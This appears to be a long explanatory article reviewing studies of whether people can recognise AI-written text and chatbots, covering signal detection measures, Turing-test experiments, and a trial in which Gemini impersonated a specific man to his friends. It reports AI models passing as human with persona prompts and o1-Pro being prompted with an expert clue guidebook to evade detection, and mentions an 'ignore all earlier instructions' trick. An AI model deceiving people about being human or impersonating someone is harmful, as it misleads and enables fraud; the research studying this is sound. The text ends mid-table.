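# Can people tell AI-written persuasion and deception from human writing?

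## What the experiments measure

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write emails, news reports, reviews and political messages that look like human writing. People use some of this text to persuade or deceive. Since about 2020, psychologists and computer scientists have tested whether readers can recognise text written by a model, and whether they can resist a text or chatbot meant to change their minds or mislead them. The term "AI text" covers anything a large language model generated, with or without light editing by a person.

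The main accuracy figures differ widely. In *TURING*, Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues (2026) collected judgements of 500 texts, half of them human-written, from 214 participants. About 59 percent of the answers were correct, where guessing would give 50. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, by Wang, Xing and colleagues, reports 87.6 percent for 19 annotators across 16 datasets and nine languages. Both figures can be right, because the readers and the texts were different. Percent correct is also a poor measure of how well a reader can tell AI writing from human writing.

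### Author, truth and influence

Some experiments ask readers whether a human or an AI wrote a text. Some ask whether a report is true or a message honest. Others ask for neither judgment and instead measure how far a text or conversation shifted readers' attitudes. This shift, usually measured in points on a scale from 0 to 100, is the persuasion effect.

A reader can judge correctly whether a text is true and still be wrong about whether a human or an AI wrote it. Knowing the author is little help in judging truth, since people write plenty of false text and AI writes plenty that is accurate. In *Interrupting the Chain*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) had 504 participants rate news fragments on separate sliders for origin (human or machine) and veracity (real or fake). Participants correctly identified 68.1 percent of the fake content but only 58.4 percent of the AI content. The gap was wider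 for true fragments written by a model, where participants correctly judged 65.8 percent to be true but only 44.6 percent to be machine-written.

The tasks also overlap, because people may judge who wrote a text by whether it seems true. Shen, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Human Responses to Multimodal AI Content*, asked participants why they had attributed a news post to AI, and a leading reason was that the news seemed untrue. Anyone who reasons that way will catch a model's fabrications and miss its accurate work, even if they can't recognize AI prose. The news slider results are consistent with this habit, since authorship accuracy rose from 44.6 to 58.6 percent when the AI fragment was fake.

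Influence is also separate from detection. In the study by Shen and colleagues, people who suspected AI were on the whole less willing to believe or share a post. But the researchers found 50 posts that participants rated as very probably AI-generated (a likelihood of about 0.90) and were still inclined to share, with an average of 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1. Another 50 posts, rated equally likely to be AI-generated, averaged 0.05 for sharing. The posts people were inclined to share had more emotional force and pictures that better matched the text. An intention to share doesn't show that a post changed someone's mind, and the researchers selected both groups after the fact, so the comparison doesn't show how often this happens. It does show that people can recognise AI-generated posts and still want to share them. The reverse must also happen, when a reader thinks a person wrote a chatbot's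 essay and finds the argument weak.

### Hits, false alarms and the two measures

For tasks with a right answer, such as judging authorship or truth, the standard tool is signal detection theory, which comes from research on perception. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, describe how radiologists in the 1940s were troubled to find that colleagues classified the same X-ray differently. Part of the explanation was that some doctors wanted more evidence than others before they called an image abnormal, so two doctors who were equally able to detect abnormalities could still disagree. Signal detection theory measures that ability separately from a person's readiness to say yes.

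With AI text as the signal, a reader who answers "AI" scores a hit if a model wrote the text and a false alarm if a person did. A reader who answers "human" scores a miss if a model wrote the text and a correct rejection if a person did. The hit rate is the share of AI texts that the reader calls AI, and the false alarm rate is the share of human texts that the reader calls AI. The miss rate is one minus the hit rate, and the correct rejection rate is one minus the false alarm rate, so reporting the first two rates is enough.

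The theory supposes that every text leaves the reader with some impression of machine-likeness, stronger or weaker, which one can picture as a point on a line. AI texts land further along the line on average, but the impressions vary and the two bell curves overlap. The reader picks a cut-off and says "AI" to everything beyond it. Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the distance of the cut-off from the midpoint between them. Both follow from the two rates:

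d' = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)] / 2

The function z turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.69) is about 0.5 and z(0.31) is about −0.5. Stanislaw and Todorov illustrate the formulas with an observer whose hit rate is 93.32 percent and whose false alarm rate is 30.85 percent. The z scores are 1.5 and −0.5, so d' is 2 and c is −0.5.

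A d' of 0 is chance. For a reader with no response bias, meaning no general lean towards one answer, a d' of 1 corresponds to about 69 percent correct and a d' of 2 to about 84 percent. Shen and colleagues describe an average d' of 1.64 as slightly better than guessing, but an unbiased reader would get 79 percent right at that level. A negative c means that the reader leans towards answering "AI", and a positive c means that the reader leans away from it. Some authors drop the minus sign from the formula, which reverses the meaning of the sign. In research on fake news, the signal may also be the true item, as in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023), and growing suspicion then appears as a more positive bias score. The closest measure to sensitivity in that field is discernment, the gap between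 how far people believe true items and how far they believe false ones.

If readers give ratings instead of a yes or no, researchers can plot the hit rate against the false alarm rate at every possible cut-off. The result is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under it ranges from 0.5 for a reader at chance to 1 for a perfect reader. Unlike d', this area does not depend on both bell curves having the same width.

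That equal-width assumption is the weak point of d'. Stanislaw and Todorov call it suspect for some tasks and note that yes-or-no answers cannot test it. A more practical problem is that d' has no finite value for a reader who catches every AI text, because z(1) is infinite. One correction is to add 0.5 to the number of hits and to the number of false alarms, and 1 to the number of texts of each kind. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), an experiment in which people judged whether their online teammates were human, applies this correction. It also excludes "not sure" answers, so its d' describes only the cases in which people gave a verdict.

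*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, lists a study in which 63 university lecturers recognised 57 percent of AI texts and 64 percent of human ones in academic German. That is a hit rate of 0.57 and a false alarm rate of 0.36. The formulas then give a d' of about 0.53 and a c of about 0.09, which indicate weak sensitivity and a slight bias towards answering "human". Other entries in the review give only a conclusion. For example, eight surgeons read personal statements by fellowship applicants and, according to the entry, could not distinguish the authors. With only eight reviewers, that result is almost no evidence either way.

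Loth and colleagues also report a hit rate: participants identified 44.6 percent of truthful AI fragments as AI-written. They describe this as below chance, but because the figure covers only AI texts, a tendency to answer "human" could produce it. Their data do allow d' to be calculated for judgments of truth. Participants judged 75.1 percent of the fake AI fragments and 34.2 percent of the truthful ones to be fake, which gives a d' of about 1.1.

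### Two courses that look alike

In a hypothetical training experiment, a reader judges 100 AI texts and 100 human texts, one at a time. The reader then takes one of two courses, followed by a second test that is as hard as the first.

| | Hits (of 100 AI texts) | False alarms (of 100 human texts) | Correct overall | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 | 40 | 60% | 0.51 | 0 |
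| After course A | 75 | 25 | 75% | 1.35 | 0 |
| After course B | 75 | 55 | 60% | 0.55 | −0.40 |

Course A taught the reader something about AI text, while Course B only made the reader answer "AI" more often, for 130 of the 200 texts instead of 100. After Course B, the reader catches 15 more AI texts but also mistakes 15 more human texts for AI. Overall accuracy stays at 60 percent, and d' hardly changes. The extra suspicion is not a gain in skill, and whether it is worth having depends on how much of the reader's daily reading is AI text.

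If the experimenters had tested the reader on only the 100 AI texts, the two courses would have looked equally successful, because the reader's score would have risen from 60 to 75 percent after either one.

Researchers do make this mistake, or come close to it. In studies of games that teach people to spot misinformation, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham found teams that had collected ratings of true news and then left them out of the main analysis or the paper. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) is an example of better practice. It describes a training session that used 50 AI-generated images and only 7 real ones, a mixture that might well teach people to answer "AI" to everything, so the researchers calculated both sensitivity and the criterion. Sensitivity rose by 0.36, while the criterion moved by −0.12, towards "AI", a shift small enough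 to be chance. This suggests that the course worked more like A than like B, at least for images.

### One text or a pair

The reader in the invented example took a single-text test. Many experiments use a forced-choice test instead, which shows one human and one AI text together and asks which is which. The reader no longer needs a cut-off, since it is enough to compare two impressions and pick the more machine-like. Readiness to say "AI" therefore largely drops out. Sensitivity comes straight from the proportion of correct choices:

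d' = √2 · z(proportion correct)

The formula contains √2 because the reader compares two impressions, and both vary. The difference between them has a mean of d' and a standard deviation of √2, because their variances add. The chance that the difference has the right sign is therefore the area under the normal curve below d'/√2, and solving for d' gives the formula. The same proportion equals the area under the ROC curve, so researchers can convert ratings to d' as well. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) cites an experiment in which people judged short German chat messages with an area of 0.82, which corresponds to a d' of about 1.3.

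Judging pairs is easier than judging single texts. The untrained reader above, with 60 percent correct and a d' of 0.51, should pick correctly from about 64 percent of pairs. That would rise to 83 percent after course A but only 65 percent after course B, so a forced-choice test would show that course B barely improves the reader's ability to tell the texts apart. Percentages from the two kinds of test are not directly comparable, because 60 percent correct on pairs is a d' of only 0.36.

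Some lean can survive in the form of a preference for whichever text comes first. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, ran forced-choice tests with 3,824 people, each of whom judged a single pair of answers to a question about a short story. With answers from OpenAI's GPT-4 the people showed no such preference. GPT-4 itself, in the role of judge, leaned heavily towards the first answer. The wording of the question mattered as well. When the AI answers came from the later GPT-5, people who had to find the AI answer reached a d' of 0.77 and people who had to find the human answer only 0.27, although in a pair the one choice settles the other. (These values lack the division by √2 that would put them on the single-text scale, where they come to roughly 0.54 and 0.19.)

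A forced-choice test lets readers compare an AI-written text with a human one, but a suspicious email arrives alone, and its reader has to decide how much evidence is enough. Judging a text, whether alone or in a pair, also differs from live conversation. *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (2024) points out that someone who questions a partner directly can set traps and follow up weak answers, while the reader of a finished text has only what is on the page. Reading a finished text is probably the more common situation, because many exchanges reach more people than the person they address.

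### Design choices that move the results

Short texts give readers less evidence of who wrote them, and a difference in length between human and AI texts can reveal which is which. Laubrock found that human and AI chat messages differed considerably in length, so he cut every message to its first 25 words and discarded any that were shorter. Zhao and colleagues did not equalize lengths in their GPT-4 experiments. The model's answers were longer than the human ones, and people used length as a cue, meaning a feature that readers take, rightly or wrongly, as a sign of who wrote the text.

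Genre has a large effect on detection. Participants in the study by Kalashnikova and colleagues found structured and factual formats easier to classify as human or AI-written than more complex genres. For poetry, *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites an accuracy of 46.6 percent, slightly below chance. Images also make a difference. In the study by Shen and colleagues, d' was 0.87 for text-only social media posts and 2.83 for posts with text and an image. An overall figure for "AI-generated posts" can therefore be a poor measure of how well people detect AI-written text.

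Results also depend on the model and the instructions it received. Laubrock used three kinds of AI messages. For the first, the prompt asked only for a natural, everyday message to a group chat. For the second, the model also received other messages by the same student as a guide to style. The third kind was revised after students pointed out what still sounded like AI. A reader who does well on the first kind may do badly on the third, and many studies test only one kind. The model's age also needs checking, because a recent paper may test older models. *Interrupting the Chain* appeared in August 2026, but the newest of its seven models, GPT-4o, dates from 2024.

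Experimenters can show readers whatever the model produced, or generate many outputs and keep the best. According to *LLM or Human?* (2026), Köbis and Mossink found that detection depended on which method they used. A test with hand-picked outputs measures the combined work of a model and a human editor, which is closer to what a careful propagandist would do than to a bot posting thousands of unread messages. Selection can also help make a test fairer. Zhao and colleagues kept only human and model answers that showed a correct understanding of the story, so that readers could not identify the author from a mistake.

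The experiments differ in their readers as well as their texts. Crowd workers who judge a few texts for a small fee are a different population from people who write with chatbots every day. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* cites work in which such daily users identified AI-generated non-fiction with high accuracy. An average over a mixed crowd can hide a few very good readers, while results from 19 annotators show what some people can do but not how many others could do the same.

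The last choice is the share of AI texts that readers expect. In *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), models wrote about 98 percent of the texts, but the researchers did not tell the 1,054 participants this. Ratings of human and machine texts hardly differed, and the paper concludes that people cannot tell them apart. That may well be true, but participants who assumed an even mix would have called many AI texts human for that reason alone. The small number of human texts also makes it hard to measure how often people mistake human writing for AI writing. Experimenters could state the share and vary it, as Laubrock did with language models as judges.

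Asking participants whether a text was written by a human or AI prompts them to suspect AI, but outside the laboratory most readers may not be thinking about AI at all. In *Most People Don't Realize When a Personal Message They Receive Was Written by AI*, the psychologist Molnar describes an experiment with more than 1,300 people in the United States, some of whom read AI-generated messages, such as an apology, with no information about the author. As the title indicates, most people who receive such a message this way do not realise that AI wrote it.

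Researchers and commentators have drawn three different conclusions from these results, which depend heavily on the set-up. Some conclude that readers cannot tell AI text from human writing, and that any defence that relies on their judgement will fail. Others conclude that practised readers can tell, often very well, and that the poor averages come from testing people with little experience of AI text. A third group concludes that detection matters little, because AI messages persuade even people who know that a machine wrote them.

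## The view that readers cannot tell

On this view, most people cannot tell a competent AI text from human writing, or a well-prompted chatbot from a person in conversation. Loth and colleagues take this view in *Can Humans Tell?* and recommend cryptographic records of a text's origin as a defence. The evidence comes from finished texts and live chat. The chat results are more striking because people could ask their partners almost anything.

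### Finished texts

Kalashnikova and colleagues gave participants an even mix of human and AI texts from ten genres. After quality checks they kept 7,943 judgments, about 37 per participant. Participants were right 59 percent of the time, which for a reader with no bias is a d' of about 0.46. With that many judgments, luck is not a plausible explanation, so these readers could tell the difference a little, but not well enough to help much in practice. A teacher with the same ability who marked 100 essays, half of them by AI, would misjudge who wrote about 41. Participants also leaned slightly towards answering "human", which helps anyone who wants to pass off AI text as their own.

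Participants could pick descriptors to justify an answer, but doing so had very little effect on their accuracy. When they answered "AI", they tended to pick monotony or a lack of coherence. They improved by only 0.1 to 0.2 percent over the course of the experiment. Two automatic detectors reached 88 percent on the same collection, so the texts contained clues that the human readers missed.

Loth and colleagues found that people were even less able to tell AI text from human text. Their participants rated the origin of each news fragment on a slider, as in *Interrupting the Chain*. The AI fragments came from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, LLaMA-2 13B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B. The researchers checked these fragments for factual consistency, so that participants could not recognise AI text by its made-up facts. Across 2,318 judgments, the average ratings of human and machine fragments differed by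 0.04 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant (p = .38). Each model's average rating was between 0.44 and 0.55, on a scale from 0 (certainly machine) to 1 (certainly human).

The result for the small models matters most for persuasion and deception. LLaMA-2 13B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B are open-weight models, so anyone can download them and run them on their own hardware. If their news reports pass for human writing as well as GPT-4o's do, a propagandist does not need an account with a large AI company that might notice the abuse.

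Professional readers have done no better in several small studies. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* lists one in which 45 psychologists and psychotherapists could not tell AI advice from expert advice in replies to newspaper readers' questions about mental health. In another, seven university instructors scored close to chance at identifying machine-generated student questions. The review also lists a larger test in which 600 crowd workers could not distinguish various kinds of AI text from human text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* cites older studies in which people judged self-descriptions with 50 to 52 percent accuracy and untrained readers could not recognise the output of GPT-3, a model from 2020.

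The age of these models, if anything, supports the view. Readers who already struggled with GPT-3 and GPT-4 are unlikely to find later models easier, unless they have since learned what to look for. In short-story experiments by Zhao and colleagues, readers' sensitivity fell when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.

### Poetry

Some of the earliest and best-known results come from poetry. In 2021 Köbis and Mossink paired human poems with poems by GPT-2, a 2019 model that now looks primitive. According to *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021), judges who were offered money for correct answers still identified the author only about half the time, and they overestimated how well they had done.

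In the first experiment, the judges still preferred the human poem in 57 percent of cases, and telling them who had written what did not strengthen the preference. Readers evidently responded to some difference between the two kinds of poem, even though they did not recognise it as a sign of the author. Judges were also more accurate when the researchers took GPT-2's poems at random than when people had picked the best ones. *Who Wrote This Line?* (2026), a study of classical Chinese poetry, likewise links these judges' difficulty to human intervention in the poems.

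Porter and Machery's 2024 experiment used a stronger model, ChatGPT-3.5, and famous poets such as Shakespeare, Emily Dickinson and T.S. Eliot. According to Smithsonian Magazine, each of the 1,634 participants read ten poems, five by one of these poets and five by ChatGPT in the same poet's style. Participants correctly judged whether a human or AI had written a poem 46.6 percent of the time. In a separate experiment, readers rated the AI poems higher for rhythm and beauty.

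Ten poems for each of 1,634 people make more than 16,000 judgments, so a score 3.4 points below chance is not an accident. If readers had no bias toward either answer, that score corresponds to a d' of about −0.17. Some critics, including Davis (2024) in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, thought the poems a poor match for the originals. *Who Wrote This Line?* cites a similar result for Japanese haiku, where participants could not tell human work from AI work and often took good AI haiku for human. A haiku has only 17 syllables, so readers have very little text to judge.

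### Live chat

In 1950, the mathematician Alan Turing proposed the classic test of whether people can tell a machine from a human through conversation, rather than just by reading. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two witnesses, one human and one machine, and both try to convince the interrogator that they are the human. The interrogator then decides which one is human, and the machine passes if interrogators cannot reliably choose correctly.

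Researchers call this the three-party test, and it is a forced-choice test. Many experiments use a simpler two-party version, in which the interrogator talks to one partner and says whether that partner is a human or a machine. This version corresponds to a single-text test.

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, reported two such experiments with five-minute conversations. The journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), added a third with fifteen-minute conversations. The participants in the first two were 126 psychology undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that recruits paid participants. Each played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as human witness, on a screen that looked like a messaging app with two chats open. The researchers analysed 1,023 games, with a median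 length of eight messages.

The language models received one of two prompts. The minimal prompt told the model that it was taking part in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human, and gave it useful context such as recent news. The persona prompt also told the model to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. To check whether interrogators were paying attention, the researchers included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. The table gives the results, with d' calculated from the share of correct choices using the forced-choice formula.

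| AI witness | Prompt | Length of chat | Chosen as the human | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | persona | 5 min | 73% | −0.87 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | persona | 5 min | 56% | −0.21 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | minimal | 5 min | 38% | 0.43 |
| GPT-4.5 | minimal | 5 min | 36% | 0.51 |
| ELIZA | (fixed rules) | 5 min | 23% | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | minimal | 5 min | 21% | 1.14 |
| GPT-5 | persona | 15 min | 59% | −0.32 |
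| LLaMa-3.1-405B | persona | 15 min | 56% | −0.21 |
| ELIZA | (fixed rules) | 15 min | 17% | 1.35 |

When GPT-4.5 used the persona prompt, interrogators mistook it for the human in 73 percent of games. Undergraduates did slightly better than the Prolific group, perhaps because they could ask fellow students about campus life, but they still chose the model 69 percent of the time.

Without the persona, neither GPT-4.5 nor LLaMa passed reliably. Undergraduates identified both at rates clearly above chance. The Prolific group also identified them more often than not, but not by enough to rule out luck. GPT-4o with the minimal prompt did no better than ELIZA. How much this dependence on the prompt weakens the result depends on the danger being considered. A customer who meets an ordinary company chatbot has a fair chance of recognising it, but a fraudster will write a persona, since doing so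 takes only a paragraph of typing.

The fifteen-minute experiment, with 205 new Prolific participants and 396 games, addressed the obvious objection that five minutes is too short. The median conversation now ran to 22 messages, and GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. Interrogators became better at spotting ELIZA but still did not pick out LLaMa or GPT-5. Jones and Bergen suggest that tests of an hour or more could be harder for the models.

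The interrogators' questions may explain part of the failure. In 61 percent of games they made small talk about the witness's day or job, and in half they asked about opinions, feelings or experiences. Models are trained on a great deal of human writing about these topics. Interrogators did best when they typed something strange, such as random letters, or used a known trick for derailing chatbots, such as an order to ignore all earlier instructions. Few did either, and Jones and Bergen point out that those who did may simply have been better interrogators.

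Neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots consistently predicted how well interrogators did, and the fifteen-minute experiment gave the same result. But the researchers did not recruit experts or reward accuracy, and they gave no feedback between rounds, so interrogators could not learn which of their ideas about machines were wrong.

### Chat experiments with other outcomes

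Earlier three-party tests had very different results. Jones and Bergen cite some with older language models in which interrogators identified the machine more than 90 percent of the time, equivalent to a d' above 1.8. Models had improved by 2025, but the comparison with GPT-4o in the table suggests that this explains only part of the difference. GPT-4o was a capable model, and interrogators still identified it in 79 percent of games when it was not given a character to play. A three-party test result therefore applies to a model together with its prompt, and a poorly instructed model's failure is weak evidence of what a determined deceiver could achieve.

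By far the largest experiment, *Human or Not?* (Jannai, Meron and colleagues, 2023), was an online game that collected over ten million guesses from more than 1.5 million players in one month. A player chatted for two minutes with an anonymous partner and then guessed whether it was a person or a bot. Messages were limited to 100 characters, and each side usually sent four or five. The bots ran on Jurassic-2, GPT-4 and a model from Cohere, with prompts that gave them names, jobs, moods and spelling mistakes. They paused as if typing, had access to the day's local news and weather, and sometimes left the chat when a player was offensive.

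Players guessed correctly in 68 percent of games, including 60 percent of games with a bot and 73 percent of games with a human. Jannai and colleagues describe the 60 percent as not much higher than chance, but it is only the hit rate, and players mistook a human partner for a bot only 27 percent of the time. Together the two rates give a d' of about 0.87, nearly twice the sensitivity of Kalashnikova's readers, and a c of about 0.18, which means players leaned towards answering "human". The true sensitivity may have been higher, because some human players imitated bots for fun, which caused false alarms.

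The researchers also compare their 68 percent with Turing's forecast that the average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. The comparison is loose, since the game allowed only two minutes and the 68 percent includes games between two humans. Turing's 70 percent was also a guess about what computers would manage by about the year 2000, not a pass mark. His own criterion was whether interrogators would go wrong as often as they do when a person is the impostor.

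The difference between the game's results and Jones and Bergen's shows how strongly detection depends on the opponent. Players in the game, who had two minutes to chat and a limit of a hundred characters per message, could detect the bots of 2023 moderately well. Jones and Bergen's interrogators had more time and a real human for comparison, but did worse than chance against GPT-4.5 in a well-chosen role.

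### Imitating one particular person

All these models only had to pass as human, not as a particular person. A fraudster who writes to a victim as her brother has a harder task, because she knows how her brother writes. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of impersonation in *Who are you?* with an experiment called the Personal Imitation Game. An interrogator chats with two people under false names. One is the target, whom the interrogator knows, and the other impersonates the target. They discuss a set problem, such as how to get a baby elephant off a skyscraper roof, for up to ten minutes. The interrogator then says which one is the target. The set topic prevents questions that only the target could answer.

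When only humans played, in ten groups of three friends or acquaintances, interrogators found the real target in 17 of 30 rounds. That is hardly better than the 15 expected from guessing, even though the players knew each other well.

The researchers then had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, with no further training, impersonate one of them. They gave it his personality test results, a description of his style, a short autobiography and, for each reply, relevant passages from an archive of about 434,000 messages he had sent or received over ten years. Twenty of his friends played without knowing that an AI was involved. When the AI took his place and a friend tried to impersonate him, interrogators chose the AI in 7 of 10 rounds. When the AI played against the real man, they chose him in 13 of 20 rounds.

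Even friends of several years often took the AI for the real person, and only 6 of the 20 reported suspecting an AI when the researchers asked them afterwards. The question itself suggests that an AI might have been involved, and the researchers have no figure for how many people would have suspected one after a session with no AI. Friends who noticed something odd said the impression was overdone. The AI used too many emojis, repeated a greeting in the same format and said "let's gooooo" too early, when the real man tends to say it at the end of a conversation. It also didn't push back when someone called it incompetent.

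The experiment is much too small to rank the players. As Wellyanto and colleagues stress, neither 7 out of 10 nor 13 out of 20 differs significantly from chance. They also cite work in which AI imitations of specific people failed with acquaintances but did far better with strangers. The experiment fixed the topic of conversation, but this restriction would hinder victims less often in everyday life, because a suspicious sister can ask what her brother gave her for her birthday.

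### From the results to the conclusion

Finding no significant difference does not show that there is no difference. A p-value above .05 means that the data are compatible with no difference, but they may be equally compatible with a moderate one. To show that readers cannot tell, researchers would need an equivalence test, which Loth and colleagues did not report. In such a test, researchers name in advance the largest ability they would regard as negligible, then show that the plausible range for the true value lies entirely below it.

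The study's sample of human writing may also have been tiny. If participants saw human fragments as rarely as the 2 percent share suggests, only about 46 of the 2,318 judgments concerned human texts. The margin of error around the difference would then be about ±0.29 standard deviations, and the study could easily have missed a true d' of 0.3. It is unclear from the published numbers how many human judgments there were. A difference of 0.04 with the reported t value of 0.87 would require several hundred. The reported total is also inconsistent with the paper's statement that 1,054 people each rated at least five fragments, which would give more than 5,000 judgments. The study is therefore weak support for its very confident answer, "they cannot".

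The same problem affects the weaker results from live chat. Undergraduates chose LLaMa with the persona prompt as the human in 49 of 108 games, or 45 percent, and Jones and Bergen count this as a pass because it is not significantly below 50. But given the margin of error, the rate could be anywhere from about 36 to 55 percent. At the lower end, interrogators would have been right 64 percent of the time, which is how well they did against GPT-4.5 without a persona. Their results against ELIZA show that they were paying attention and that the test can detect a large difference, with a d' of about 1, but not that it would detect a small one. The range is wider still for the game with the imitated researcher, where 13 correct choices out of 20 are compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 43 to 82 percent.

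This objection does not apply to GPT-4.5 with its persona, because its 73 percent is significantly different from chance. But that result does not support the claim that people cannot tell. Interrogators who noticed no difference between the two witnesses would have been right half the time. To be wrong in 73 percent of games, they must have noticed a difference and drawn the wrong conclusion from it. Readers in Porter and Machery's poetry study did the same to a lesser degree. They may have expected the smoother, more pleasant poem to be the human one, when ChatGPT's poems were smoother than T.S. Eliot's.

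Jones and Bergen accept much of this. They say the test measures how well a witness matches the interrogator's idea of a human, or departs from the interrogator's idea of an AI. Some people judged ELIZA to be human because they did not think an AI would be so rude. A player in the game by Jannai and colleagues told a bot that its typo had helped convince him it was human, though the designers had told some bots to make mistakes. Jones and Bergen also wonder whether the human witnesses would have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they, like the model, had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

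Wrong ideas about the signs of AI writing are easier to correct than an inability to see any difference, which gives some hope to those who think that people can learn. But interrogators could not fix the problem by reversing their answers, because they would then have been right about GPT-4.5 with the persona in 73 percent of games but wrong about GPT-4o without one in 79 percent. They would need to know which signs had become unreliable. Until they do, the practical warning from Loth and colleagues applies even more strongly than they suggest, since a person with a negative d' does worse than one who tosses a coin.

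An average is also a poor guide to individuals. The 59 percent average accuracy in the study by Kalashnikova and colleagues could mean that everyone did slightly better than chance, or that fewer than a quarter of the participants were right 90 percent of the time while the rest guessed. The truth is probably somewhere in between, since the researchers found that several personal characteristics, though not age, affected accuracy.

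Loth and colleagues report that people who said they were familiar with fake news judged the source of a text more accurately, with a correlation of .35. These people may have been more suspicious rather than more skilled. Because 98 percent of the fragments were machine-written, anyone who answered "machine" every time would have scored close to 98 percent. The improvement over the first 15 to 20 fragments may likewise only mean that participants had begun to guess how much of the material was AI-written.

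The chat experiments are no better suited to finding talented individuals. Each participant in the five-minute tests acted as interrogator only four times. Someone who guesses has a one in sixteen chance of getting all four right, so if all 284 participants guessed, about 18 would have a perfect record, and nobody could tell them from real experts. To find out whether such experts exist, researchers need to test each reader on many texts and choose readers for their experience.

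## The view that practised readers can tell

On this view, people who handle AI text every working day recognise it reliably, even if the average student or crowd worker does not. These practised readers include editors, proofreaders and writers who use chatbots.

### Differences between readers

Some people can tell AI text from human text well, even in a group not selected for skill. In *Can human intelligence safeguard against artificial intelligence?*, Chein, Martinez and Barone (2024) showed 187 young adults in the United States 96 news texts each, about 50 words long and half of them written by ChatGPT 3.5. Participants were right 57 percent of the time on average, with a d' of 0.40, but the best tenth all had a d' above 1. Luck does not explain the spread, because with 48 texts of each kind, chance alone would give the d' scores a standard deviation of about 0.26, and the actual figure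 was 0.56.

Participants who did well on a nine-item test of abstract reasoning also told the texts apart better. The predicted d' was about 0.8 higher for someone who solved all nine puzzles than for someone who solved none. Empathy made no measurable difference. Heavy users of smartphones and social media were no better at telling the texts apart. They mistook AI text for human more often, but their d' was not significantly lower, so they may have been readier to answer "human". Chein and colleagues did not measure how much their participants wrote with chatbots, which is the kind of practice that later work linked to better detection.

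### Five annotators and 300 articles

The best evidence for this view comes from Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*. They hired annotators through the freelancing website Upwork to read and label texts. The human texts were non-fiction articles of roughly 1,000 words or less from eight American publications, including the New York Times and Scientific American. For each one, they gave a language model the title, subtitle, publication and approximate length and had it write its own article, so topic and length were of little help in telling the two apart.

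Annotators saw one article at a time, without its title, and did not know that the articles came in pairs. They decided whether a human or an AI had written it, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, highlighted the passages that influenced them and explained their decision in a paragraph. They never learned which answers were wrong. The study used five batches of 60 articles, half of them written by humans.

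GPT-4o wrote the AI articles in the first batch. Four of the annotators were "non-experts" who had never used language models or did not use them for writing. The five "experts" used ChatGPT daily or weekly, and most worked as editors, proofreaders or writers.

| First batch | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d' | c | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four non-experts | 56.7% | 51.7% | 0.13 | −0.11 | 4.03 |
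| Five experts | 92.7% | 4.0% | 3.20 | 0.15 | 4.39 |

These false alarm rates come from the paper's table of averages. Its running text gives 52.5 percent for non-experts and 3.3 percent for experts, which would make d' about 0.11 and 3.3, so the discrepancy hardly matters. The non-experts could barely tell the articles apart, and the experts seldom made a mistake of either kind. Yet the two groups were almost equally confident, so a reader's confidence is a poor guide to whether they can tell.

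One of the non-experts used chatbots every day, but for work in finance, and two others wrote for a living but had little or no experience of AI. Recognising AI text may take experience of both writing and chatbots. Four people are too few to establish that, but it would explain why Zhao and colleagues found no systematic link between people's self-reported chatbot use and either their sensitivity or their criterion. Asking a chatbot for recipes gives people much less practice than editing its prose.

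### How the experts qualified

The experts' first score needs to be read with care, because Russell and colleagues used it to select them and required at least 90 percent. They began with five annotators of varied backgrounds, and one of them, who edited AI text every day, did almost perfectly. They then recruited ten more people with professional experience in editing or writing who often used language models, and gave them five articles that most of the original group had got wrong. Five of the ten got at least four right and went on to the full batch, where four of them reached 90 percent.

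The experts' skill was real, since their hit rate would have fallen on new articles if luck had played a large part in their selection. In the second batch, with articles by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, their hit rate averaged 94.0 percent, slightly higher than before, although false alarms rose to 10.0 percent.

The selection does matter for estimating how common the skill is. Only four of the ten recruits with a suitable background qualified, so the paper's title is too broad in describing people who frequently use ChatGPT for writing as accurate detectors. The true share could be higher, because a reader who gets 80 percent of such difficult articles right would still fail the five-item test about one time in four.

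The later batches were meant to be harder. In the third, GPT-4o paraphrased its own articles sentence by sentence. The fourth used o1-Pro, a reasoning model that OpenAI released during the study. For the fifth, the researchers paid the experts to write down the clues they looked for, compiled these into a guidebook and told o1-Pro to write articles that a reader using the guidebook would take for human writing. The table gives averages for the five experts, with d' calculated from those averages. Its last two columns show the hit rate of one expert, Annotator 3, and the result when at least three of the five had to agree.

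| AI articles | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d' | Annotator 3's hit rate | Majority vote errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0% | 10.0% | 2.84 | 100% | 0 of 60 |
| GPT-4o, paraphrased | 94.7% | 4.0% | 3.36 | 93.3% | 0 of 60 |
| o1-Pro | 79.3% | 3.3% | 2.65 | 16.7% | 1 of 60 |
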